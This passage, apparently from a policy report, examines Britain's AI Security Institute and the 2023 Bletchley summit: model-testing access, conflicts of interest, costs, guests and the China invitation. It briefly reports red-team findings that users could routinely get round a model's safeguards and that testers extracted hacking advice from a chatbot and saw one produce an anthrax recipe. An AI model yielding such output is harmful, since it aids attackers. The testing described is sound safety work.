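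| Mythos | Anthropic | In April 2026, while Anthropic kept the model from the public |

The three early tests were a real change from 2022, when only OpenAI's staff and a few contractors tested GPT-4. But all three involved the companies that had made the June 2023 promise, so they are better evidence for Sunak's private bargain than for the statement with nine companies. Two people told TIME that the test of Gemini Ultra found no significant new risks. British and American testers, working together on a version of Claude, found that users could "routinely" get round its safeguards, and that the model was better than any other they had tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research.

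Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how easily a company could depart from the practice. *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge* reports that Google DeepMind confirmed it had shared the model with the institute, but not before releasing it. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, wrote that the company had set "a dangerous precedent" by releasing the model without details of its safety tests. They could ask Google to clarify its commitments but had no rule to enforce. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, contrasted Google with OpenAI and Anthropic, which were building closer relationships with the testing bodies.

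The institute was at its most influential in spring 2026. It had about 100 staff and £360 million in government funding, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Its American counterpart expected about $10 million that year. When Anthropic announced Mythos but held it back for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. It published findings six days later, and security experts cited them widely. Its testers had found major safety gaps in every leading model they examined, and got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

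The arrangement looked much less secure by the autumn. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reported on 25 September that the two companies might not let the institute test their new models. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. A year earlier, critics had contrasted both companies favourably with Google.

The institute can test openly released models without asking anyone, because it can download them. Many come from Chinese companies that were never party to the testing statement. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Attackers can download these models as soon as the institute can, so its tests can warn the government but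 can't prevent a release.

Ministers also take advice from the institute. Its directors in November 2026 were Nate Burnikell and Henry de Zoete, Sunak's former adviser (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). On 30 November, Burnham read to a parliamentary committee from a letter they had sent him. The directors warned that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development, according to a transcript published by the MP who had questioned Burnham (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The Straits Times reported that the directors also told Burnham that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof these methods would work on more powerful systems.

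In May 2023 Sunak had heard a similar warning from three chief executives and had almost no staff who could assess it, whereas Burnham heard his from government employees who had spent three years testing models. This expertise within government is the clearest gain from the policy, but it is limited. The Star reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train and create their leading models, and the directors' warning was partly about what happens inside those companies.

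### Goodwill, secrecy and staff links

The institute's dependence on the companies has affected its behaviour as well as its access. Irving told TIME that he wanted to preserve relationships with the laboratories, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". Because the institute needs the companies' permission to test their models again, it has a reason to be tactful about what it finds. TIME added that ministers also had a reason not to offend the companies, because they wanted their investment.

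Defenders can point out that the companies benefit too. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, said developers try to fix the problems it reports and "actually strengthen their system with us". Hogarth called AI safety work "a global public good". On this view, a friendly institute finds more faults than a hostile one that never sees the models. The argument was persuasive while the companies kept sending models, but it depends on their continued cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and bringing top technical staff into government, but conclude that its operating model has been under threat because it has no legal power to demand access. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading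 "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder.

A law requiring access would reduce the problem but not remove it. If Britain made testing a condition of selling a model in the country, a company might delay its British launch instead, and the rule would not cover models the company used only internally.

The institute has also been criticised for secrecy. TIME found that it often did not publish its results or say whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Without that information, the public has to trust the institute, much as ministers once had to trust the companies. Some secrecy is necessary, because testers who watched a chatbot produce a recipe for anthrax should not publish the method. Even The New York Times agreed not to name that chatbot. Mian told MPs in 2023 that officials wanted to work in the open as far as possible but had to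 strike "a fine balance". Still, the institute could often report that it had found a serious fault, and whether the developer had fixed it, without explaining how to exploit it.

Critics also worry about where the staff come from. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic, Leung came from OpenAI, and some partner organisations had worked for the companies whose models they would help to test. When the government appointed Hogarth, it said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models, and he sold his Anthropic stake after he joined. He has called that decision "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and as of May 2026 it could soon be worth $900 billion.

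Selling shares deals with one kind of conflict of interest, but it does not affect friendships, habits of thought or the prospect of a later job. Some staff describe their time at the institute as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. Most staff can earn no more than £145,000, and many gave up company packages worth millions. The Taskforce said in 2023 that its appointees would be subject to the usual government rules on taking outside jobs afterwards. Hogarth defended the appointments on practical grounds, arguing that the government could not test frontier models without people who understood them, and in 2023 most of those people worked for the companies or had recently left them. Some appointees have stayed, including Leung, whose promotion the Cabinet Office announced three years later in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

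## Organising a leaders' summit in under five months

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023 but did not name Clifford and Black to lead the preparations until 10 August, nine weeks later. Ministers promised then to confirm the final dates "shortly", according to the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced*. The same day, the law firm Akin's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) listed other gaps. The government had no guest list and no stated end product, and it had not made clear who was in charge or settled whether civil society groups and China would take part. Akin wrote that many people feared the summit would not happen on time.

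Foreign officials were losing patience with Britain's planning. City AM's *Sunak's global AI safety summit plans 'vague' despite provisional autumn date* cites a Politico report that officials from four countries had urged Britain to hurry up. One embassy official called the provisional date of "early November" "pretty vague", and a senior European diplomat asked for faster planning so that the meeting could produce something of substance. The government replied that its talks with other countries were "already in full flow". O'Callaghan (2023) reported in *Rishi Sunak told success of global AI summit rests on China's attendance* that there was still no date or guest list on 23 August. The government announced the dates and venue the next day.

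The table shows how late the main arrangements fell into place.

| Step | Days before the opening |
|---|---|
| Sunak announces the summit | 147 |
| The government names the envoys | 83 |
| The government announces the dates and venue | 69 |
| The envoys begin formal talks | 58 |
| The government publishes the programme | 16 |
| Kamala Harris confirms that she will attend | 6 |
| Ursula von der Leyen's calendar shows that she will attend | 5 |

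### Two envoys from outside

Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that both envoys were "hauled in from outside", which he called unusual. The description fits Clifford, who had spent 12 years investing in new technology companies, better than it fits Black. Black was a civil servant on leave at Oxford and had already represented Britain at the G7 and G20. The government said Clifford was one of the few people from the private sector to get such a diplomatic job.

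The government gave the two men a joint brief to bring together the leading AI countries, companies and experts and get them to agree a shared approach to the risks. Judging by their careers, it wanted both men because Black knew how governments negotiate a text and Clifford knew the companies and the technology. But Clifford also dealt with governments and travelled to Beijing.

DSIT, the department in charge, also needed the help. It was six months old when the envoys arrived, and Mian told MPs after the summit that it still had to build up its international expertise, especially on AI. Clifford said he had found an "extraordinary talent base" there. He thought ten weeks of dealing with other countries had probably made its officials the best qualified in the world on the international side of AI, though he admitted to "a tiny bit of bias".

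Ministers told an MP in a written answer that the work was spread across government, including teams in DSIT, the Foreign Office and Britain's embassies. Donelan opened the formal talks in September and hosted a meeting with civil society groups, while the envoys spoke to governments and the leading AI companies. Embassies explained the plan abroad. In the Washington AI Network's *The UK's first-ever 'AI Safety Summit' preview with Paul Rennie OBE*, a diplomat at the British embassy told an American audience that the aim was to agree on "a floor" for AI safety, not a ceiling. British and Irish experts discussed the summit's objectives at the ambassador's residence in Dublin, according to a diary by Gina Neff of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy.

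Mian said the same officials set up the summit and handled the G7's talks on AI. This made it easier to keep Britain's positions consistent, but it also meant they were preparing for two negotiations at once.

### What Clifford had to learn about bargaining

Clifford told ChinaTalk that he had to learn "different modes of influence" quickly. In a start-up, everyone with shares gains if the company succeeds, so they have a reason to cooperate. Government has nothing comparable. He would have liked a "crash course" in incentives and decision-making inside and outside the British system.

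Clifford had arrived with what he called a narrow view of the task, which was to work out what Britain wanted in AI and what it could trade for it. But the large technology companies had other business with the British government. Parliament was finishing the online safety bill, which made internet platforms responsible for dealing with harmful content, and Clifford said that some people in big technology companies "were not thrilled about" it. The bill became law on 26 October, six days before the summit. When Britain asked one of these companies for help with AI safety, it could weigh the request against everything else it wanted from ministers. Clifford said the same was true of countries.

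He gave no example of a concession on one subject in return for help on another. His account is good evidence that the negotiations affected each other, but it does not show that Britain treated the companies more leniently in other negotiations to get them to Bletchley.

Clifford credited the speed of the work to political backing. He said things get done in government when there is clarity and urgency from the top and "real air cover", meaning protection by senior politicians. When his interviewer remarked that he had had that protection, as well as new organisations and money, Clifford joked that he was "playing on easy mode". Few government projects have a prime minister who wants them finished by a fixed date, so his experience is weak evidence of how quickly British officials could normally organise such an event.

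### Washington, Brussels and New York

The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, mattered most among the Western governments. Clifford told MPs that his team spoke to the White House and the Department of Commerce weekly, then daily as the summit approached. He called commerce secretary Gina Raimondo's speech at Bletchley a "full-throated endorsement" of British leadership.

British ministers were less confident in private. Bloomberg's *Sunak's AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023) quotes one as saying that American technology companies might press Biden to keep regulation light, and that Washington was happy to leave Britain the tricky job of bringing other nations together. Politico wrote that the summit had strained relations with the United States and the EU, where officials saw it as an "irritating distraction" from their own plans, according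 to The Week's press round-up, *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?*. Clifford was defending his own work a week after it had gone well, so he had reason to stress the harmony. But the accounts are compatible, because officials can resent a meeting and still talk every day about how to make it succeed.

In September the European Commission said only that it was reflecting on whether to take part, according to *EU's von der Leyen to attend Britain's AI summit* (Coulter, 2023). The British team spent a lot of time with Commission officials. Clifford noticed that von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had described the risks of AI in her annual policy speech in much the same terms as Sunak. She had also called for an expert body like the UN's climate panel, so the planned science report offered her something close to that.

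Clifford told MPs that Britain and the EU were closely aligned on AI safety, although they disagreed about how to regulate AI in general. Limiting the summit to safety therefore had a diplomatic advantage, because a meeting about AI law would have set Britain's reliance on existing regulators against the EU's draft AI Act.

Britain also raised AI at the United Nations. It held the Security Council's rotating presidency in July, and Cleverly chaired the council's first meeting on AI on the 18th. That let Britain discuss the subject with the other permanent members, including China, five weeks before the summit had a date. In September Dowden gave Britain's speech to the General Assembly in place of Sunak and devoted much of it to AI. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, later came to Bletchley. Officials also consulted the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process,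 according to the UK government's summary of its preparations.

### A broad first day and a divided second

Clifford said the organisers decided early that the first day would be "broad and inclusive". Every government would attend, along with companies, academics and civil society groups, to discuss the risks of frontier AI and how to reduce them. He said the organisers had always planned a smaller session for the second day, in which Sunak would discuss model testing with like-minded countries and companies.

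The organisers added a ministerial track to the second day later, when they realised they had too much material for one day. Donelan chaired the track, which ran alongside Sunak's session. It was for governments only and open to all 28 countries, and its main result was the agreement on the science report.

Bloomberg's article of 21 October supports Clifford's account of the leaders' session. It describes a first day hosted by Donelan, followed by a meeting of a small group of governments and large companies convened by Sunak. The restricted session was therefore planned at least eleven days before the summit and cannot have been a response to a quarrel at Bletchley.

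The format let the organisers discuss risk with everyone and security testing with allies, and the ministerial track gave the remaining governments useful work while Sunak met the smaller group. But it was confusing to outsiders. At the committee hearing a week later, the MP Aaron Bell was still trying to find out which of Thursday's meetings the Chinese minister had attended.

Schaake, who chaired one of the roundtables, recalled that delegates had to pass through security between seven and eight on the first morning, although the programme did not start until 10:30. They spent the time drinking coffee and meeting one another, which she thought might have contributed to the summit's success. Some of the older AI researchers were "a little bit starstruck", having never expected to share a platform with government leaders. The leaders began the second day with a session called "AI safety priorities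 for 2024 and beyond", according to the prepared text of *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (von der Leyen, 2023).

### A hundred seats and 24 other events

Clifford wanted the 100 or so guests to be a roughly even mix of ministers, company heads, academics and civil society representatives, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told UKTN (2023) that the lack of space was a "downside of Bletchley Park" but had forced his department to be disciplined about the guests and the agenda.

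The organisers did not keep to the limit. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees names 120 bodies besides the host:

| Type of body | Number |
|---|---|
| Foreign governments | 27 |
| Companies and other industry organisations | 40 |
| Universities, research institutes and civil society groups | 46 |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 |

Even with one delegate from each, attendance would have exceeded 100. The mix was also less even than it looks, because half of the 40 industry organisations were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

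The list includes organisations but not the people they sent. In January 2024, two and a half months after the summit, the Labour MP Andrew Western asked ministers to publish the names. They told Parliament that they would do so once they had followed data protection procedures.

The government held or supported 24 events before the summit for people who would not be attending. It ran four official events with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade body techUK and the Royal Society. Others were for investors, think tanks and business leaders. Clifford answered questions from the public on X on 2 October, and Donelan did the same on LinkedIn two weeks later.

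The UK government said in its introduction to the summit that the four official events would "feed directly into the summit planning", but the timetable left little room for that. The events took place on 11, 12, 17 and 25 October, and officials published the *AI Safety Summit programme* (2023) on 16 October, too early for the last two to influence it. According to Bloomberg, officials also hoped to finish the wording of the Declaration by 25 October, the day of the Royal Society's event on future risks.

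Participants also raised subjects beyond frontier AI, such as jobs, bias and financial crime. The main theme officials drew from the events was the need for a clearer, evidence-based picture of the risks, and they suggested that Britain was well placed to lead an international assessment. This matched the science report they were already planning. Their summary is weak evidence that the consultation shaped the plan, because officials wrote it themselves and did not try to find out how many participants held each view.

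Besides writing their open letter, civil society groups organised a People's Panel on AI, with 11 members chosen to represent the public, according to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023). Some critics softened once the summit began. One told PoliticsHome he was "pleasantly surprised" by the range of people and issues, and thought British officials had listened to concerns about their original framing. He still worried that governments might treat the agreement as "job done".

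### Who came and who stayed away

British newspapers judged the summit in advance by how many national leaders would come. On 17 October, after the BBC reported that the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, might decline, Downing Street said it was "confident" that key players would attend, according to LBC's *No 10 insists it is 'confident' in AI summit* (2023). By 21 October, Bloomberg's sources expected Scholz, Biden and Canada's Justin Trudeau to stay away. France's Emmanuel Macron and Japan's Fumio Kishida had not decided, and Italy's Giorgia Meloni was the only G7 leader from outside Britain who had accepted.

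She was still the only one when the summit opened. Harris came in Biden's place, but only for the second day, according to LBC's *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit?*. Canada sent its industry minister and Australia sent its deputy prime minister. Bloomberg reported that Germany would send its digital minister. Von der Leyen, Guterres and Elon Musk also came.

Gill took the late confirmations as a sign of how hard it had been to win over world leaders. Harris confirmed publicly only on 26 October, and von der Leyen's plans became public the next day. Harris may have committed earlier than she announced, since Bloomberg had already reported that she was due to attend, and Sunak remembers getting a promise much earlier that she would come. But the Commission had avoided committing itself in September, and the war that began in Israel and Gaza on 7 October then put von der Leyen's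 visit in doubt. The war was probably also why the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, did not come as planned.

Two days before the summit opened, reporters asked Sunak's spokesman whether the prime minister felt snubbed by other leaders. He answered "No, not at all" and said Britain had brought together the right group of experts, businesses and world leaders, but he could not provide an updated guest list, according to the Press Association's *Downing Street denies AI summit being snubbed by world leaders* (2023).

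Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, thought the rank of the attendees mattered. He told Bloomberg that the summit was about Sunak "appearing as a world leader", so "it does matter who turns up". Britain largely failed to attract leaders, and he was right that this hurt the summit's publicity. It did much less harm to the agreements, because officials had drafted the Declaration before the leaders arrived, and every G7 country joined both the Declaration and the testing statement whether or not its leader was there. Bloomberg's sources also said that every invited nation was sending senior representatives.

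### The cost in money and staff

The summit cost the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology £27.7 million in the financial year 2023–24, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. That is about £185,000 for each of the 150 people who attended, and more than a quarter of the £100 million the government had given the Taskforce for two years. The department gave no breakdown, and its figure excludes any spending by other departments or the police.

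Some of the money presumably went on preparing a small museum site for heads of government. A volunteer's account in FCDO Services' *Scaling the summit* describes more than ten temporary structures at Bletchley Park, an accreditation and security centre in Milton Keynes's football stadium, and an emergency services hub at a concert venue. Workers were still fitting out the interior when the volunteers did their walk-through. A larger conference centre would have needed less building, so choosing Bletchley for its symbolism probably added to the cost.

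When an MP asked how many officials were working on the summit, ministers named the teams involved but gave no figure. Ministers said in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the government's AI policy directorate and the AI Safety Institute together had roughly 200 officials in February 2024. That total is only a rough guide to the summit's staffing, because many of those officials worked on other things and it leaves out officials in the Foreign Office and the embassies.

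The organisers also relied on volunteers from elsewhere in government. One of them, the head of sustainability at FCDO Services, spent two days looking after the Australian delegation, getting ministers to the right place, arranging their meetings with other delegates and finding umbrellas during Storm Ciarán. She wrote in the FCDO Services account that volunteers had some guidance but learned much of the job as they went.

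### What the haste gained and cost

The deadline helped to produce results. Ciaran Martin argued in an article for the Blavatnik School of Government that bureaucracies need deadlines to act, and that large technology companies are as bureaucratic as governments. Bletchley fits his view, because Britain got its agreements within five months of announcing the summit. The Institute for Government, which had called the summit a gamble, judged afterwards in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that it had succeeded, and noted that concrete announcements had not been guaranteed.

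The short timetable did some diplomatic harm. Heads of government plan their travel far ahead, and Britain gave them less than ten weeks' notice of the date. More notice might have brought one or two more of them, although it could not have prevented a war from disrupting their plans. Britain's long silence over the summer also annoyed the officials whose help it would soon need. Sunak could have avoided part of that delay by appointing his envoys in June, which would have given them nine more weeks.

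The summit also took up much of the department's attention. A government witness later told a committee of the UK Parliament that the department had put so much effort into the Taskforce and the summit that it had ended up talking mostly about safety, and that he wished it could give innovation equal emphasis. Mian told MPs in November that ministers hoped to publish their response to the white paper consultation by the end of 2023, but they published it on 6 February 2024. The same department was responsible for the response and the summit, though Mian did not blame the summit.

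Relying on temporary envoys had a drawback, as Clifford left on 10 November, eight days after the summit ended. When Bell asked whether Britain should appoint a permanent representative for later summits, Mian said the department had not decided. Clifford said Mian could phone him if he needed advice.

### Recruiting South Korea and France

The organisers wanted a follow-up summit from the start. According to The Week, a government insider told the Financial Times that naming the next host was one of four key results they were seeking. Bloomberg reported in October that Britain hoped for two summits a year. Clifford told MPs that getting agreement to meet again after six months instead of twelve was "a bit of a coup". The gap was shorter because the science report could be out of date within a year. He expected companies to release their next models in the summer of 2024 and wanted governments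 to have the report just before then.

Clifford's brief testimony is the main account of how Britain recruited the two hosts. He said that Britain had "pitched" the meetings to South Korea and France as AI safety summits and that both had accepted on that basis, but that the content would be "for the hosts" to decide. He did not say what either country wanted in return. Britain already had close contact with South Korea, whose president was due to visit later that month. France accepted even though Macron had stayed away from Bletchley, which is another reason to doubt that governments were uninterested if their leaders did not attend.

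Britain secured two future hosts in advance so that the series could continue without Sunak, who was likely to lose the next election. In doing so, it gave up control before governments had agreed on the purpose of the series. The next meeting, in May 2024, had already dropped "safety" from its name. Britain kept some influence over that meeting by co-hosting it with South Korea, as a minister told MPs in the UK Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

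## The decision to invite China

When Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, Downing Street called it an opportunity for "like-minded countries" to come together, according to City A.M.'s *Sunak in DC*. British officials normally use that phrase for allies with shared values and security ties, which excludes China. But when reporters asked whether Britain was forming an alliance against China and Russia, Sunak's spokesman said no and spoke of finding ways to address AI's risks "globally". Fifteen weeks later, ministers confirmed that they had invited China.

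### From June to the eve of the summit

Over the summer, people outside government argued for inviting China. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, held a small expert workshop on what the summit should try to achieve. Garfinkel and Heim report in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* that several participants thought the summit might be a "fleeting opportunity" to bring China into global AI governance. One disagreed and thought Chinese participation could make the summit less productive.

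When the government named its envoys on 10 August, it still had not said whether China would take part. On 21 August Darren Jones, the Labour MP who chaired the Business and Trade Committee, wrote that China "ought to be" there, according to UKTN's *China should be at UK's AI summit, says Labour's Darren Jones* (2023). He accepted that tension between China and the United States would keep military uses of AI off the agenda.

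At the end of August, James Cleverly went to Beijing, the first British foreign secretary to visit China in five years. He met the vice-president, Han Zheng, and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, according to the UK government's *Foreign Secretary's meetings with China's Foreign Minister and Vice President, August 2023* (2023). MPs had called the government's China policy "incoherent". Cleverly replied that Britain had to talk to China about global problems, but that he would also raise areas of strong disagreement, as PoliticsHome's *Foreign Secretary Defends China Diplomacy Despite Criticism From MPs* reported.

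The politics became much harder ten days later, when British newspapers revealed that police had arrested two men in March on suspicion of offences under the Official Secrets Act, one of them a researcher in Parliament. The researcher denied spying for China, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2025. At the G20 summit in Delhi, Sunak told the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, that he had "very strong concerns" about interference in British democracy, and Beijing called the reports a "political farce", according to Hong Kong Free Press (2023). On 11 September the former Conservative leader Iain Duncan Smith said in Channel 4 News' *'I don't believe [China] should be at the AI summit'* (2023) that China should not attend.

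Ministers went ahead anyway, and Cleverly confirmed on 19 September that Britain had invited China, HuffPost UK reported. The day before, China Daily (2023), a state newspaper, had complained in an editorial that Britain wanted China there only "in some capacity", perhaps on the sidelines. It called on Sunak to "show some backbone" and make China a full participant.

Clifford told ChinaTalk that the government had decided "early on" that it could not credibly hold an international conversation about governing AI without at least inviting China. He joined the preparations only in August, so "early on" may mean well after the June announcement. The public record supports a decision by mid-September but not an earlier one.

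China took some time to commit publicly to attending. On 26 October Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, confirmed that China had accepted the invitation, but said "we'll wait to see everyone who actually turns up" (LBC, *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*, 2023). Sunak said the same day that he could not be completely certain China would attend. On 17 October the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), published two days before the summit, suggested that China was keeping open the option of withdrawing at the last minute, partly because of those restrictions.

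### What Clifford heard in Beijing

Clifford also went to Beijing with other members of the summit team, which must have been during the ten weeks he spent on the preparations. Relations between the two countries were tense, especially over technology, and he told ChinaTalk that he had expected a difficult reception but found himself "pushing on an open door" with both officials and companies. He said the Chinese were very keen for their academics and some of their companies to attend, which the British had not taken for granted.

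Clifford was most struck by how the people he met classified the dangers. Staff at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, gave a presentation on risk and safety that covered AI systems copying and improving themselves. They also discussed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Clifford said the list could have come from a Western online forum about AI safety. He said China and the West had not developed separate ways of talking about AI safety, although they had on other topics.

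His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, was not surprised, because he thought Chinese researchers had taken the framework from the Western debate. Clifford did not know how much of the similarity came from borrowing. If most of it did, the presentation is weak evidence that Chinese scientists had developed the same concerns independently. The similarity was still useful to a negotiator, because two sides that already use the same categories can start drafting sooner.

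A shared list of risks is also weak evidence of what a government will do about them. Other evidence of Chinese opinion again came from scientists. Several prominent Chinese academics signed the extinction statement in May, and on 26 October the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese academics joined a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said he would not be surprised if Chinese officials had cleared the paper beforehand. If they had, he suggested, they might share the concern, or they might want to take part in safety talks for other reasons, such as gaining time for China's own AI development.

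### A thin layer and a thick one

Clifford's two layers, a thin global one and a thicker Western one, determined what China could take part in. Everyone, including China, could discuss the risks, agree a general statement about them and nominate experts for the science report, but only allies would discuss testing new models before release.

The testing required more trust than a general statement on risk. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the testing was "quite intrusive" and depended on shared values and long-standing security cooperation. A general statement needs neither, because a government can sign it without revealing anything about its own models or intelligence.

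The design also dealt with some of the objections from the GovAI workshop, where participants had worried that people would speak less freely with Chinese representatives in the room and that other countries might lose enthusiasm for the event. Garfinkel and Heim noted that smaller side meetings would partly solve this problem. But such meetings also gave China a reason to complain. China Daily called it "ludicrous" for a leading AI country to attend and wait for decisions made by "like-minded" countries.

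Schneider raised a more serious weakness when he told Clifford that Bletchley was an easy case. Governments can readily agree that a new technology is important, he said, and the difficulty would come when they tried to set limits on it. Clifford thought this was fair, but argued that the thin layer created a dialogue and that words agreed in 2023 might provide a "bridge" to more difficult periods. The layered design made the summit possible, but it left China out of the layer that contained the only practical check on AI developers.

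### The argument for inviting China

Sunak (2023) made the case for inviting China in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October. He said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" "without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. His ministers and outside supporters explained the reasoning in more detail.

Supporters of inviting China argued first that it was a leading AI power. Few people disputed this, and the British government ranked China ahead of Britain. Jeffrey Ding, a specialist on Chinese technology at George Washington University, told Henshall that China and the United States were the two major developers of frontier models. But he also said that ErnieBot, the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot, lagged behind ChatGPT and sometimes performed worse even in Chinese. In 2023 the argument therefore relied partly on the progress China was expected to make.

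Ministers then argued that dangers from Chinese AI could reach Britain. In a written answer of 17 October (UK Parliament, *China*, 2023), they said the government could not protect the public from AI's risks if it excluded one of the leading nations. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, told City A.M. (*UK minister*) that using one method of ensuring safety in China and another in the rest of the world "would not be safe".

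This is consistent with what Clifford told MPs, because an AI product's effects can spread beyond the country where it is sold. He said Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it, so the two groups were in "separate universes". If someone in China used a Chinese model to make a pathogen or attack a computer network, Britain could still suffer, even if no British customer had used the model.

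Supporters of the invitation also had to show that the West could not just hold China back. Garfinkel and Heim thought export controls on chips would probably only delay China in building high-risk models. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Henshall there were "real reasons to question" Washington's hope that export controls would be enough.

The least certain part of the case for inviting China was the claim that an invitation would influence Chinese policy. Garfinkel and Heim argued that China would be more willing to adopt rules it felt it had helped write, and that its policy would become harder to change as it developed its own regulations. They thought other forums would probably exclude China or move too slowly, so Bletchley could be the only chance. One workshop participant who studied Chinese AI policy agreed that the summit could influence China for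 the better. These were informed opinions that nobody could test before the summit.

Sunak argued only for "at least trying" to engage China, so Britain would have met his standard by sending the invitation even if Beijing had refused. His argument holds for global agreements, because an agreement that omits one of the two largest AI developers leaves a large part of the risk untouched. It is too strong as a claim about every part of AI strategy, since a week later Sunak left China out of his own testing agreement, which he called a landmark.

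### The Conservative case against

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, published a letter on 26 October asking him to withdraw the invitation. She wrote that she was "deeply disturbed" by it (City A.M., *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules*). Duncan Smith said the government's stance "smells of appeasement" and that engaging with China "only makes us look weak" (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*). He was one of five Conservative MPs whom China sanctioned in 2021, according to the House of Lords Library.

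Their dispute with Sunak went beyond AI. Before losing office, Truss had been preparing to label China a "threat" to Britain. Sunak preferred "epoch-defining challenge", and his government described its policy as protecting British institutions, aligning with partners and engaging where this served the national interest. Inviting China to Bletchley fitted the last part of that policy, but people who thought the policy too soft saw the invitation as a concession.

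**Espionage.** Critics had evidence besides the arrests. Chatham House pointed out that Britain and its allies had blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state for the 2021 attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email software, and that the heads of the British and American security services had made an unprecedented joint appearance in 2022 to warn about China. Camrose replied that the summit would discuss safety and "absolutely not" advances in AI, which Britain would share only with allies. The format supports his claim, because the talks on testing took place without China. Chinese delegates presumably attended the Taskforce's demonstrations of misuse, but officials chose the material knowing who would be watching. China could still learn how other governments thought about the subject.

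Truss's main comparison was with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. In 2020 Dowden, then digital secretary, had ordered its equipment removed from Britain's 5G network by the end of 2027. Truss thought the government should have been as cautious about the guest list. The comparison is weak because Huawei's equipment would have given a company close to the Chinese state a lasting place in British infrastructure, whereas the invitation was to a two-day summit.

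Truss wrote that the Chinese state had used technology to help oppress millions of people and that it saw AI as a means of control. Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher, told Henshall that China was doing cutting-edge work on computer vision and using it for surveillance at home, which somewhat conflicted with the values it endorsed in international agreements. The ministers who defended the invitation did not deny any of this, but answered that safety talks were necessary anyway.

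That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The summit's scope excluded ordinary facial recognition, so China could present itself at Bletchley as a responsible AI power without having to discuss its surveillance. Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology who led the delegation, told the opening session that China developed AI while "respecting the rights and interests of humanity", according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023).

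Truss wrote that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. The Declaration created no legal obligations, which limited the damage China could do by breaking it but also made China's agreement less valuable. Clifford told MPs that China's existing AI rules were much stricter than any in the West, partly because a state without freedom of speech has to control its models more tightly. Such controls may prevent some misuse, but censors don't look for the same things as biosecurity experts.

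Drexel and Trager disagreed over whether rivals can cooperate on a narrow subject. Trager cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported despite their hostility. Drexel said American diplomats had repeatedly tried to separate common interests, such as climate change and space debris, from the wider rivalry with China, and believed that Beijing always put the rivalry first. The treaty shows that such cooperation is possible, but it is a poor guide to how much Bletchley could achieve, because it is legally binding and international inspectors check compliance with it.

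The invitation also divided people who wanted a tougher China policy. Bob Seely, a senior Conservative on the foreign affairs committee who had pushed for a tougher line, told Forrest and Devlin that the invitation was "broadly good news". He feared that China would learn what others were doing and then go its own way, and that dictators would use AI to detect dissent before it happened. But he did not want to exclude China before talks had begun. He expected open and closed societies to compete for influence over countries in the middle, such as India, and that is a reason to argue with China in front of those countries. After the summit another Conservative, Aaron Bell, told Clifford that he thought the invitation had been sensible.

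### What Washington wanted

The American position before the summit is harder to establish. China Daily blamed "Washington's objection" for Britain's hesitation in September, but it is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in portraying Britain as a follower of the United States. Chatham House, a more neutral source, wrote only of an underlying expectation that Britain would align more closely with the American approach to China.

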